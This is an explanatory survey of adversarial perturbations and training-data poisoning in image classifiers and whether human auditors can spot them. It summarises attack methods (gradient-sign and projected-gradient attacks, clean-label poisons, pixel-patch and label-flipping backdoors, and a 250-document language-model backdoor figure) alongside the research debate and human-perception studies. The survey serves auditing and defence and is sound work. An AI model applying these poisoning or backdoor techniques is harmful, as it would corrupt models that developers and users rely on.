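# Can people read adversarial and poisoning perturbations? Auditing training datasets for changes the eye misses

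## Adversarial perturbations, data poisons and what an audit must establish

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine learning model's input, most often an image, calculated to mislead the model. A data poison is a training example that someone has altered or inserted so that a model trained on it behaves as that person wants. An attacker can use adversarial perturbations to make data poisons, and both can leave a picture looking normal to a person. Someone who checks a dataset by eye before a model is trained on it may therefore miss these changes, either because they are too faint to see or because they are visible but meaningless to the person looking.

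Much of the research uses image classifiers, models that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. A common dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as trucks, dogs and frogs. Each image is only 32 by 32 pixels.

### How a gradient yields a perturbation

A classifier is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in pixel values and produces a score for each class. To train it, developers supply labeled pictures and a loss function, which measures how far the scores are from the right answer. A computer then calculates the gradient of the loss, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each parameter were increased slightly. It moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole training set.

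An attacker can run the same calculation the other way round. The parameters now stay fixed, and the gradient shows, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

perturbation = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

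Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the parameters, L the loss and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each pixel's change, up or down, and ε (epsilon) sets the size of the change. In the paper's best-known example, the network GoogLeNet classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After the perturbation, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although no pixel value had changed by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

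Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes are enough because their effects add up. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the results. A CIFAR-10 picture holds 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels, three colours each). Suppose these numbers run from 0 to 1 and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising each number that has a positive weight by 0.03, and lowering the others by the same amount, increases the total by about 0.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the total by less than 0.02. Deep networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for small changes to add up in the same way.

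Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the developer and the attacker into a single formula:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ, within an allowed range, that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer part, the developer looks for parameters that keep the loss small despite that perturbation. For the inner part, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which replaces the single step of the fast gradient sign method with a series of smaller ones. The attacker starts from a random point within the allowed range, computes the gradient, changes every pixel slightly, brings any pixel that has passed the limit back within it, and repeats. Twenty rounds cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 87.3% to 45.8%, even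 though Mądry and colleagues had trained the network to resist the attack. The method is still the standard benchmark attack in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

Their limit on CIFAR-10 was 8, usually written 8/255. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, call it standard practice in work on both adversarial examples and poisons. A colour image stores red, green and blue values for each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 lets each value move up to 8 steps either way, about 3% of the scale, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once. The limit only roughly approximates what the eye can see. Mądry and colleagues chose this kind of limit to capture similarity between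 images as people perceive it, and wrote that the field needs fuller notions of that similarity.

### Attacking a model and attacking its training data

An attacker can perturb an input to a deployed model so that the model gets it wrong, without changing the model's parameters. Such an input is an adversarial example, and the US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls the attack evasion. An attack on training data happens earlier and lasts longer, because it damages the parameters of any model trained on the data.

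The same altered picture can be both an adversarial example and a data poison. Fowl and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a hen so that an existing classifier would identify it as an ostrich. The picture is an adversarial example when given to that classifier and a poison when placed in a training set under the label "hen".

Poisoners have different goals. An availability poison, also called an unlearnable example, is meant to make a model perform badly overall. Fowl and colleagues perturbed every training image in CIFAR-10 within the 8/255 limit, left the labels unchanged, and trained a new network on the result. Its accuracy on clean test images was 6.25%, compared with 94.56% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for random guessing. Random noise of the same size only reduced accuracy to 90.52%. The poisoner need not be malicious. Fowl and colleagues have in mind a social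 media company that perturbs users' photographs before publishing them, so that nobody who scrapes the site can train on them.

A targeted poison changes the model's answer for one or a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this with a classifier that separates dogs from fish. For example, they took a test photograph of a fish and slightly altered a photograph of a dog until the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally for an input) nearly matched those for the fish. The altered picture still looked like a dog, and they added it to the training set with the label "dog". Learning that label led the retrained model to classify the fish as a dog too. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 runs, each with a different target and a single poison. Overall accuracy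 fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%. The attack also worked when each pixel value could change by at most 2/255. These conditions favoured the attacker because they retrained only the network's last layer. When they retrained all layers, on CIFAR-10, the attack needed about 50 poisons and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns in training, and the trigger is the pattern in an input that activates it. Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested a simple backdoor in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They stamped a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of some images of handwritten digits and changed the labels of those images to 0. Models trained on the mixture of altered and ordinary images were never more than 1.15 percentage points below normal accuracy on ordinary digits, but they answered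 0 at least 98% of the time when the square was present. Unlike other poisoning attacks, a backdoor requires the attacker to put the trigger into an input later. Usage varies a little between authors, and *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning.

The attacker's aim determines whether ordinary testing will help an auditor. According to NIST, availability poisoning usually shows up in a model's standard performance figures. A targeted poison or a backdoor leaves those figures close to normal, so a good test score is no evidence that the training data were clean.

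### What the attacker changes

These attacks can also be sorted by which part of the training example the attacker changes. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) divides them into label-only, feature-only and label-and-feature attacks, where "feature" means the input, for instance the pixels.

Khan and Abusaqer's white square is a label-and-feature attack because it changes both the picture and its label. A person who sees a 7 labeled 0 could catch the attack by noticing either the square or the wrong label.

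The altered dog and the perturbed hen are both feature-only attacks. They are clean-label poisons, meaning that the label still looks correct to a person, so a reviewer can catch them only by noticing the perturbation. When Zeng and colleagues had 48 professional data labellers inspect poisoned image sets, the labellers missed most poisons of this type.

A label-only attack changes labels and leaves every picture as it was collected. The crude version replaces labels at random. When Khan and Abusaqer did this to 20% of their digit images, the accuracy of one simple model fell from 90.05% to 83.00%, which makes it an availability attack. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced a subtler version called FLIP. The attacker first trains models on a private copy of the data that contains an ordinary backdoor, including its trigger, and records how their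 parameters develop. The attacker then searches for labels that, attached to the untouched pictures, would push a new model along the same path, and changes the labels that matter most for this. With 1,500 of 50,000 labels changed, the new model assigned 99.7% of the attacked class's test pictures to the attacker's chosen class when they carried the trigger.

The two classifications should not be treated as one, because FLIP creates a backdoor with no trigger in the training data for an inspector to find. Triggers can also be faint or obvious. Dey and Islam tested a wave pattern that altered 951 of an image's 1,024 pixels by at most 6 steps out of 255, and a corner patch that altered 9 pixels by up to 199 steps.

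### Noticing, naming and predicting

Reading a perturbation can mean noticing that somebody has changed something, naming what the change depicts, or predicting what it will do to a model. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next.

In a small example from Goodfellow and colleagues, a viewer could notice the perturbation but not name it, and would have had little hope of predicting the damage it did. They trained a very simple model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, worked out the most damaging perturbation, and printed it as a picture. They remark that a human observer would not readily recognise it as having anything to do with the difference between a 3 and a 7. Adding it to the digits, at a strength anyone could notice, raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

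If an audit only has to throw out bad examples, noticing is enough, provided that the inspector notices the poisons and not every harmless oddity too. This is difficult because pictures from the web come with compression marks, logos and camera noise, and almost none of it is an attack. In the comparison with random noise, the two CIFAR-10 training sets had changes of the same maximum size, but one gave a working model and the other a useless one. An inspector could have seen speckle in both sets and still not known which to reject.

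To state that a dataset is safe to train on, an auditor has to predict what a model would learn from it, or use a method that can. Naming what a perturbation looks like can help. If the speckle on a hen visibly resembled an ostrich, the auditor could guess what a model might wrongly learn from it. But a name is not enough for an audit without a prediction, and it is unnecessary if the prediction is reliable. Label-only attacks contain no perturbation, so for those the auditor has to compare each picture with its label.

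### Counting the errors

Suppose a dataset has ten images, and the third and seventh are poisons. The poison ratio is the poisons' share of the dataset, here 20%. An inspector flags the third and fifth images. The inspector missed one of the two poisons, so the miss rate (also called the false negative rate) is 50%. The inspector also flagged one of the eight clean images, so the false alarm rate (also called the false positive rate) is 12.5%.

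The inspector was right about eight images out of ten, but someone who flagged nothing would have been too, with a miss rate of 100%. An inspector who flagged two images at random would miss 80% of the poisons on average. A miss rate is informative only when compared with the rate expected from flagging the same number of images at random.

Poison ratios in practice can be far below 20%. Zeng and colleagues cite attacks that work at 0.01%, or five images in a dataset of 50,000. An inspector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 500 clean images while looking for those five, and each missed poison may matter.

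### The auditor's position

Published papers often show the perturbation as a picture of its own, made by subtracting one version of the image from the other and magnifying the result. An auditor usually has only one of the two versions. Dey and Islam assume a defender who has only the training images and their labels, with no trusted clean subset, no knowledge of the trigger or the classes involved, and no sign that an attack took place. Zeng and colleagues also assume that the defender usually does not know how the attacker made the poisons, so a check that works against one known attack is of limited use. They add that a developer who buys data or scrapes it from the web may have no trusted source for a clean sample.

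Datasets can also be too large for people to check by eye. Zeng and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. At one second per pair, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 55 years to look at them all once.

The quantities are larger again for language models, and Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, work through what they imply for automatic filters. They start from a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents, or about 287,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), were enough to plant a backdoor in models of various sizes. If a training set has 100 trillion tokens and a filter removes 99.9% of poison, an attacker would have to insert about 287 million tokens to get 287,000 past the filter. This is still only 0.00029% of the training set. The calculation also assumes that the filter has no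 false alarms. Banerjee and Aarne expect real filters to remove a good deal of harmless text, and a false alarm rate of 1% would remove a trillion clean tokens.

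## What the perturbations contain: real patterns in the data or quirks of one model

An attacker can use a gradient to find a perturbation that works without learning why it works. The perturbation may add a pattern that real pictures of the target class also contain, but that is too faint for people to use. It may also exploit a quirk in one network's parameters that a second network trained on the same pictures would not share. Researchers have found examples of both.

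### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that perturbations exploit real patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. They scale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, so that different features are comparable. For a task with two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they give three definitions:

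- A feature is ρ-useful if the average of y · f(x) is at least ρ, where ρ is above zero. Its value then tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] is at least γ. Here δ is any perturbation within the allowed range, so the feature must still point to the right class after the worst of them.
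- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more.

Suppose a feature has a usefulness of 0.3 and an attacker can shift its value by 0.5 in either direction. In the worst case, its usefulness falls to −0.2, so on average it points to the wrong class. A feature with a usefulness of 0.6 that the attacker can shift by only 0.1 still has a usefulness of 0.5 in the worst case, so it is robust.

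Ordinary training doesn't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, because any useful feature lowers the loss. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that classifiers rely on both, and that an attacker misleads them by reversing the non-robust features.

### Training on pictures that look mislabeled

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only the perturbations could teach a model the right answers. They trained an ordinary classifier, picked a target class for each training picture, and used projected gradient descent to perturb the picture until the classifier assigned it to that class. They then relabeled the picture as that class. They trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered set and tested it on the unaltered test pictures.

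They limited the overall length of each perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) rather than the largest change to any one value. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the limit was 0.5. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values in an image, a perturbation of that length would change each one by about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale.

In one version, they chose the target class at random. In the other, they gave each class the label of the next class on the list, so every picture of a deer, for example, was labeled "dog". They also used Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

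| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabeled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class and relabeled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score about 10%. The 43.7% is more striking because the visible content of that training set is misleading. A model trained only on that content would call a deer in the test set a dog, and would score close to zero. The new classifier must have learned to recognize dogs from the perturbations on pictures of deer.

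Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features. They rebuilt each training picture by starting from a random one and adjusting its pixels until a network's activations nearly matched those for the original. With a network trained to resist attacks, the rebuilt pictures carried mainly the features that network used. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way scored 85.4% on clean test pictures and 21.9% under attack at the 0.5 limit, while one trained on the original pictures scored 95.3% and 0%. As a control, they rebuilt the pictures with an ordinary network, and a new network trained on those scored 87.7% and 0%. The control pictures mostly resembled the random pictures they started from, so they too would look mislabeled to a person.

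The paper describes non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The "thus" follows because people cannot be relying on a feature if a change they barely notice can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues point out that, to a classifier, ears or a tail are no more natural than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. They call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people chose the standard by which the original and perturbed pictures count as the same. They also warn that a method that makes a model's explanations look sensible to people may do so by hiding patterns the model depends on.

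### Replies and counterexamples

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a flaw in the random-label experiment. A perturbation can push a robust feature slightly towards the new label, and because random labels are otherwise unrelated to any feature, a model can learn from even this slight push. Goh trained a simple linear model on robust features alone and got 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so visible patterns may explain a good part of the 63.3%. The same check on the next-class version gave 6.8%, below chance. Goh concluded that the next-class result was better supported.

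A feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust even if its fragile part predicts nothing. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, built features for telling trucks from frogs and found two ways to satisfy the definition. One is to add up many weak, fragile patterns until together they predict the label, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The other is to mix a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), replying for the original team in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted this point about the definition but not about the experiment. They argued that with such a mixture, the perturbation would reverse only the useless part. The new classifier would then learn to match the robust part with the wrong label and would fail on the test set.

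Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced perturbations that contain almost nothing a new model can learn from. The method is to attack one network while keeping ten others on the correct answer, by minimising

L(f, x + δ, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, correct class)

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the ten others. Within a limit of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but a freshly trained network gave the attacker's chosen class only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary projected gradient descent scored 99.6% and 52.1%.

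Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The network trained on the ordinary kind reached 23.7% accuracy on the real test labels, and the one trained on the new kind reached 2.5%. The second network had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, and it gave test pictures the shifted label 75.9% of the time. The network trained on ordinary perturbations also gave the shifted label more often than the right one, 40.4% of the time, so the hidden pattern does not always affect predictions more than the visible content does.

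A model can become fragile even when its training data contain no fragile pattern, as Nakkiran showed with a toy example. Nakkiran generated pictures that were entirely black or entirely white, added slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can tell the black pictures from the white ones even if an attacker shifts every pixel by nearly half the range between black and white. But after a deep network had memorised 10,000 of these pictures, including the wrong labels, a change about ninety times smaller flipped its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping training after one pass through the data avoided the problem.

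Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from real patterns, and a footnote in the original paper does allow for other causes. They claimed that fixing the flaws in models will not eliminate adversarial examples, because some rely on patterns that help models classify ordinary pictures. They also took Nakkiran's result as support. In their own tests, the kinds of network that learned most from the relabeled pictures were also the easiest to fool with perturbations made for the original classifier. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since they did not fool other networks and those networks learned nothing from them.

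Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new classifier was merely copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the effect also appeared in networks with a different design, so the patterns the networks use must have passed between them. Copying could have led to good results on untouched test pictures only if those patterns were useful there. I find little left to dispute, since both sides describe a model acquiring patterns from another model's outputs.

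### Telling the two kinds apart

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, set out to measure how common each kind is. They call adversarial examples "adversarial bugs" if they work without adding or removing any predictive pattern. To find them, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. They compare the copies' average output for the original picture with that for the perturbed one, and divide the difference by the typical difference between clean pictures of the two classes. A score of 1 means the copies' average output differs as much between the two versions as it typically does between, say, a cat and a dog. A score near 0 means the change affects only the attacked network.

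Whether a perturbation contains real patterns in the data or quirks of one model depends on its size. On CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when the perturbation limit was 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at the usual 8/255. Apparently, exploiting one model's quirks takes smaller changes, while attacks with a larger limit mostly change patterns that other networks also respond to.

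Crawford and colleagues also found a test that needs no extra networks. They flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the perturbed pictures, as they had done to the training pictures. Ordinary adversarial examples still fooled the network 95.1% of the time, but the network correctly classified 85.7% of those made by Nakkiran's method once they were altered. The test only works if the developer used such alterations in training, and the result depends on how strong the alterations were.

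Their method assumes that networks trained from different starting points use similar patterns, which they say will not hold for every design and dataset. They also expect most adversarial examples to lie between the two extremes. But their repeat of the earlier experiments supports both sides of the 2019 dispute. Training on next-class pictures gave 33.4% accuracy with ordinary perturbations and 7.8% with Nakkiran's.

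### Patterns that one training method uses and another ignores

All of these experiments used supervised learning, in which the model trains on labeled pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful to models trained in other ways. They tried three methods that don't use labels: contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar activations for two altered versions of one picture; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion training, which trains it to remove noise.

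They rebuilt the training pictures as Ilyas and colleagues had done, once with robust features and once with non-robust ones. They trained a network on each set, fitted a simple classifier to its activations, and compared the accuracy with that of the same training method on the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the robust set kept at least 79% of the original accuracy under every method, while the non-robust set kept as little as 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust set kept 64.5% under supervised learning but only 14.1% under diffusion training, while the robust set kept 88.0% and 86.1%.

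Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method, comparable to a backdoor pattern that happens to give the right label. Perturbations made under one method also rarely fooled models trained under another. Whether the features are real depends on the definition. Li and colleagues count a feature as truly useful only if it helps under every method, reasoning that the features people use would. A supervised classifier will still rely on the shortcuts, however they are defined.

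They also disputed the other half of the original paper, reporting that networks trained on the robust set have little resistance to stronger attacks. Crawford and colleagues found the same. At a perturbation size of 8/255, their network trained to resist attacks scored 61.6%, but one trained normally on pictures rebuilt using that network scored 2.0%. They attribute this gap to non-robust features that remain in the rebuilt pictures and that ordinary training picks up again.

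### Fragments of visible things, or artifacts

Those leftovers make sense if robust and non-robust features are not separate. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to statistical oddities of the dataset unrelated to the animal.

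They tested this by training classifiers on pictures relabeled so that only non-robust features were useful, then testing them on pictures rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the classifiers should have done no better than chance. With random relabeling, accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures was between 21% and 24%. With a fixed relabeling, which rules out the leakage Goh described, it was between 11% and 14%, hardly above the 10% expected by chance. The evidence is stronger on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where accuracy with the fixed relabeling was between 22% and 24%, compared with 11% by chance. So some non-robust features do overlap with visible ones, though many may not.

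People tend to sort patterns into signal and noise. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) proposes a third category, artifacts, for patterns that can predict something but are neither. A lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light was coming from, but the lens produced it and it was never in the scene. Non-robust features might be artifacts of deep learning in the same way.

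Non-robust features might also be real patterns that people are badly equipped to perceive. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people, and those contrasts may matter in courtship. Buckner doesn't decide between the two possibilities, and adds that the answer can depend on what someone wants the pattern for. One suggested test is to apply many methods to the same data and see whether the pattern keeps turning up. Another is to change the pattern and see whether anything else in the world changes. Li and colleagues' comparison amounts to the first test, and non-robust features did poorly in it.

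An auditor doesn't have to fully settle whether a perturbation contains real patterns in the data or quirks of one model, because a perturbation that changes what a classifier learns is a problem for the audit in both cases. The distinction matters more to a biologist, who needs to know whether a pattern belongs to the protein or to the software.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

A newer explanation starts from how networks store features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has numbers to represent them with, so the features have to share. The network ResNet-18, for example, chooses between 1,000 ImageNet classes using a list of 512 activations. If each feature is a direction in the space of activations, 1,000 directions cannot all be at right angles in 512 dimensions, and some of them must overlap. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

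aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where aᵢ is how active feature i is, vᵢ is its direction, and vᵢ · vⱼ is the overlap between two directions. The sum is interference. It usually stays small because few features are active at once. But suppose 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1. An attacker who activates each of them by 0.1 adds 1.0 to the target's reading, without touching the target itself.

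Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the best attack on small artificial networks from the overlaps between their features. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched the prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

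The same account explains why some perturbations work on several networks. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the artificial data let each network arrange its features in any way, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on all of them. On this view, whether a feature is robust or fragile depends on what it overlaps with in a given network.

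The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues compressed a CIFAR-10 network's final activations to two numbers for ten classes, and the overlaps predicted how attacks changed the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". With ten numbers, the correlation was only 0.16. In networks without such a bottleneck, it reached 0.79 when training strongly penalised large parameters, which made the networks use fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

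Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their toy networks, more superposition went with more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced both. Nobody can yet control superposition in a full-sized network, so they looked for indirect evidence in these networks. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, clean pictures activated 126 features on average and attacked pictures 351. Attacks that work by activating many features slightly would produce this increase, but other mechanisms could too. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also cautions that a formula for the attack does not by itself show that superposition causes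 the weakness.

If Gorton and Lewis are right, perturbations look like noise because the attack pushes many features whose only connection to the target is that they overlap with it. A person may therefore not be able to name any single thing in the perturbation. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabeling experiments in the same way, as training on jumbled combinations of patterns that are each somewhat useful.

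### What this means for an auditor

If a perturbation contains a real pattern, an auditor cannot dismiss it just because it looks like noise. The auditor also cannot dismiss it because the picture still plainly shows a deer, since a classifier learned to recognise dogs from pictures of deer. Crawford and colleagues' figures suggest that perturbations normally contain real patterns at 8/255, at least for standard attacks on ordinary networks. Other networks respond to these patterns too, so an auditor can look for them without having the attacker's model.

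Because a quirk of one model may not appear in another, an auditor who tests with a different network could easily find nothing. This is less of a concern for a developer who trains from scratch, since new networks learned almost nothing from Nakkiran's perturbations. It matters more when the developer builds on an existing network that the attacker also has, as in Shafahi and colleagues' attack with the altered dog. The auditor then needs to run the tests on that same network.

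Li and colleagues' results are a reason to be similarly careful about the training method. If a dataset has no visible ill effects on a supervised classifier, that is only weak evidence that it won't harm a diffusion model trained on the same pictures, and vice versa.

The views differ most on whether people can realistically name the pattern in a perturbation. If Springer and colleagues are right, some perturbations contain pieces of noses and whiskers, and a person might recognise the class if these were displayed in a suitable way. But if superposition is the main cause, an auditor would do better to measure which of a model's features a picture activates than to inspect the perturbation by eye.

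## How far people can read adversarial perturbations

If perturbations contain pieces of real objects, people might be able to make them out. Researchers have mostly tested this by showing people adversarial images and asking how a model labels them. This tests naming and, to some extent, predicting, because participants have to guess a trained model's answer. Researchers have studied noticing less.

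### Noticing that a picture has changed

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to say which photographs of birds contained a perturbation. Each participant judged 50 images, which were five versions of ten photographs: the original and copies perturbed with limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants almost always missed the smallest changes, but noticed most of those at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that attacks at 8/255, the usual limit, may be too easy to notice to count as successful.

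An auditor would probably do worse than these participants. The instructions showed participants a clean image and a strongly perturbed one, so they knew what to look for. Each photograph also came up five times, which let them compare versions. Four in five images were perturbed, whereas poisons may be rare in a real dataset.

### Guessing the machine's answer

The best-known evidence that people can name adversarial patterns comes from Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers about some pictures, and asked them to guess those answers. About 1,800 people took part in eight experiments. Five used "fooling images", patterns built from scratch that a classifier confidently labels as some object. One such image was a golden blob that the classifier labeled "bagel". The other three experiments used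 altered versions of recognizable things, such as handwritten digits.

Zhou and Firestone reported that participants picked the machine's label 74% of the time when choosing between it and a random one. They then showed participants the labels of all 48 images at once, and 88% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. When the question was simply "What is this?", 90% did.

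These are percentages of participants, and they are easily mistaken for percentages of answers. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the data to see how often people actually agreed with the machine. Someone who guesses among 48 labels for 48 images will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. The probability of getting exactly k matches by guessing is

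C(48, k) · (1/48)ᵏ · (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 48. This comes to 37.2% for one match and 26.4% for two or more. By this count, 26.4% plus half of 37.2%, or about 45%, of blindfolded participants would agree with the machine. The method can show that agreement is above chance, but it gives little idea of how strong the agreement is.

When participants chose among 48 labels, they agreed with the machine on about 10% of the images on average, or just under five images each, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments agreed with the machine on a majority of the images. The table shows both ways of counting for all eight experiments.

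| Pictures and choice offered | Participants above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static, match one of eight to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
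| Altered digits, nine other digits to choose from | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in a corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered texture, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The row for digits is probably the most relevant to poisoned data, because the original content was still easy to see. With digits, 89% of participants beat chance, but the average participant beat it by only five percentage points. Participants did much better with corner patches, but those patches can look like miniature versions of the target object.

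Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments to find out what explained the remaining agreement. One fooling image showed a fluorescent orange curve, which the classifier labeled "volcano" with over 99% confidence. A person offered "volcano" and three random labels can choose the same answer just by knowing that volcanoes are often orange. So for ten such images, Dujmović and colleagues chose competing labels that shared the visible feature. For the orange curve, these were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell to 28.5%, compared with 25% by chance. A second group of 100 people, who saw the same images with random labels, agreed with the classifier 49.8% of the time. People seem to have mostly used color and rough shape to rule out labels, while the classifier had picked its answer from 1,000 classes.

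The choice of images also matters. A few of the original 48, such as one labeled "chainlink fence", look like the object they are labeled as, while agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48. Dujmović and colleagues generated new static-like images to fool two networks. People matched these to labels no better than chance overall, and did not do significantly better than chance on any single image.

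Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that people will see a resemblance to the target class if the noise is visible, the attack works across models and conditions, and the attacked model is about as accurate as a person. Dujmović and colleagues' last experiment fits poorly with this conjecture. They used 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks classified the same way, and when people had to choose between competing labels, they picked the networks' answer slightly less often than chance.

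Both papers leave faint perturbations of photographs largely untested. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the perturbed panda, even if given the label. They also think it unlikely that their participants could have named most of the images without a list of labels. An auditor of CIFAR-10 has such a list, since the dataset has ten known classes. But the participants knew that every picture was adversarial, and they could not answer that nothing was wrong with a picture, which would be the right answer for most pictures in open inspection.

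### A bias of a few percentage points

Faint perturbations of photographs can still influence people who could not describe them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found the first good evidence of this by showing 38 participants each image for only about 63 to 71 milliseconds. In one test, a participant might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Participants chose the class the image was perturbed towards more often than chance.

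The perturbations were large, at 32 to 40 steps out of 255, so they might just have made the pictures harder to see. To check this, Elsayed and colleagues turned some perturbations upside down before adding them to the pictures. Flipping a perturbation keeps the amount and texture of the noise, but the noise no longer lines up with the picture's edges and shapes. When the right label was one of the options, people made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. The perturbations generally did not fool people who had unlimited time.

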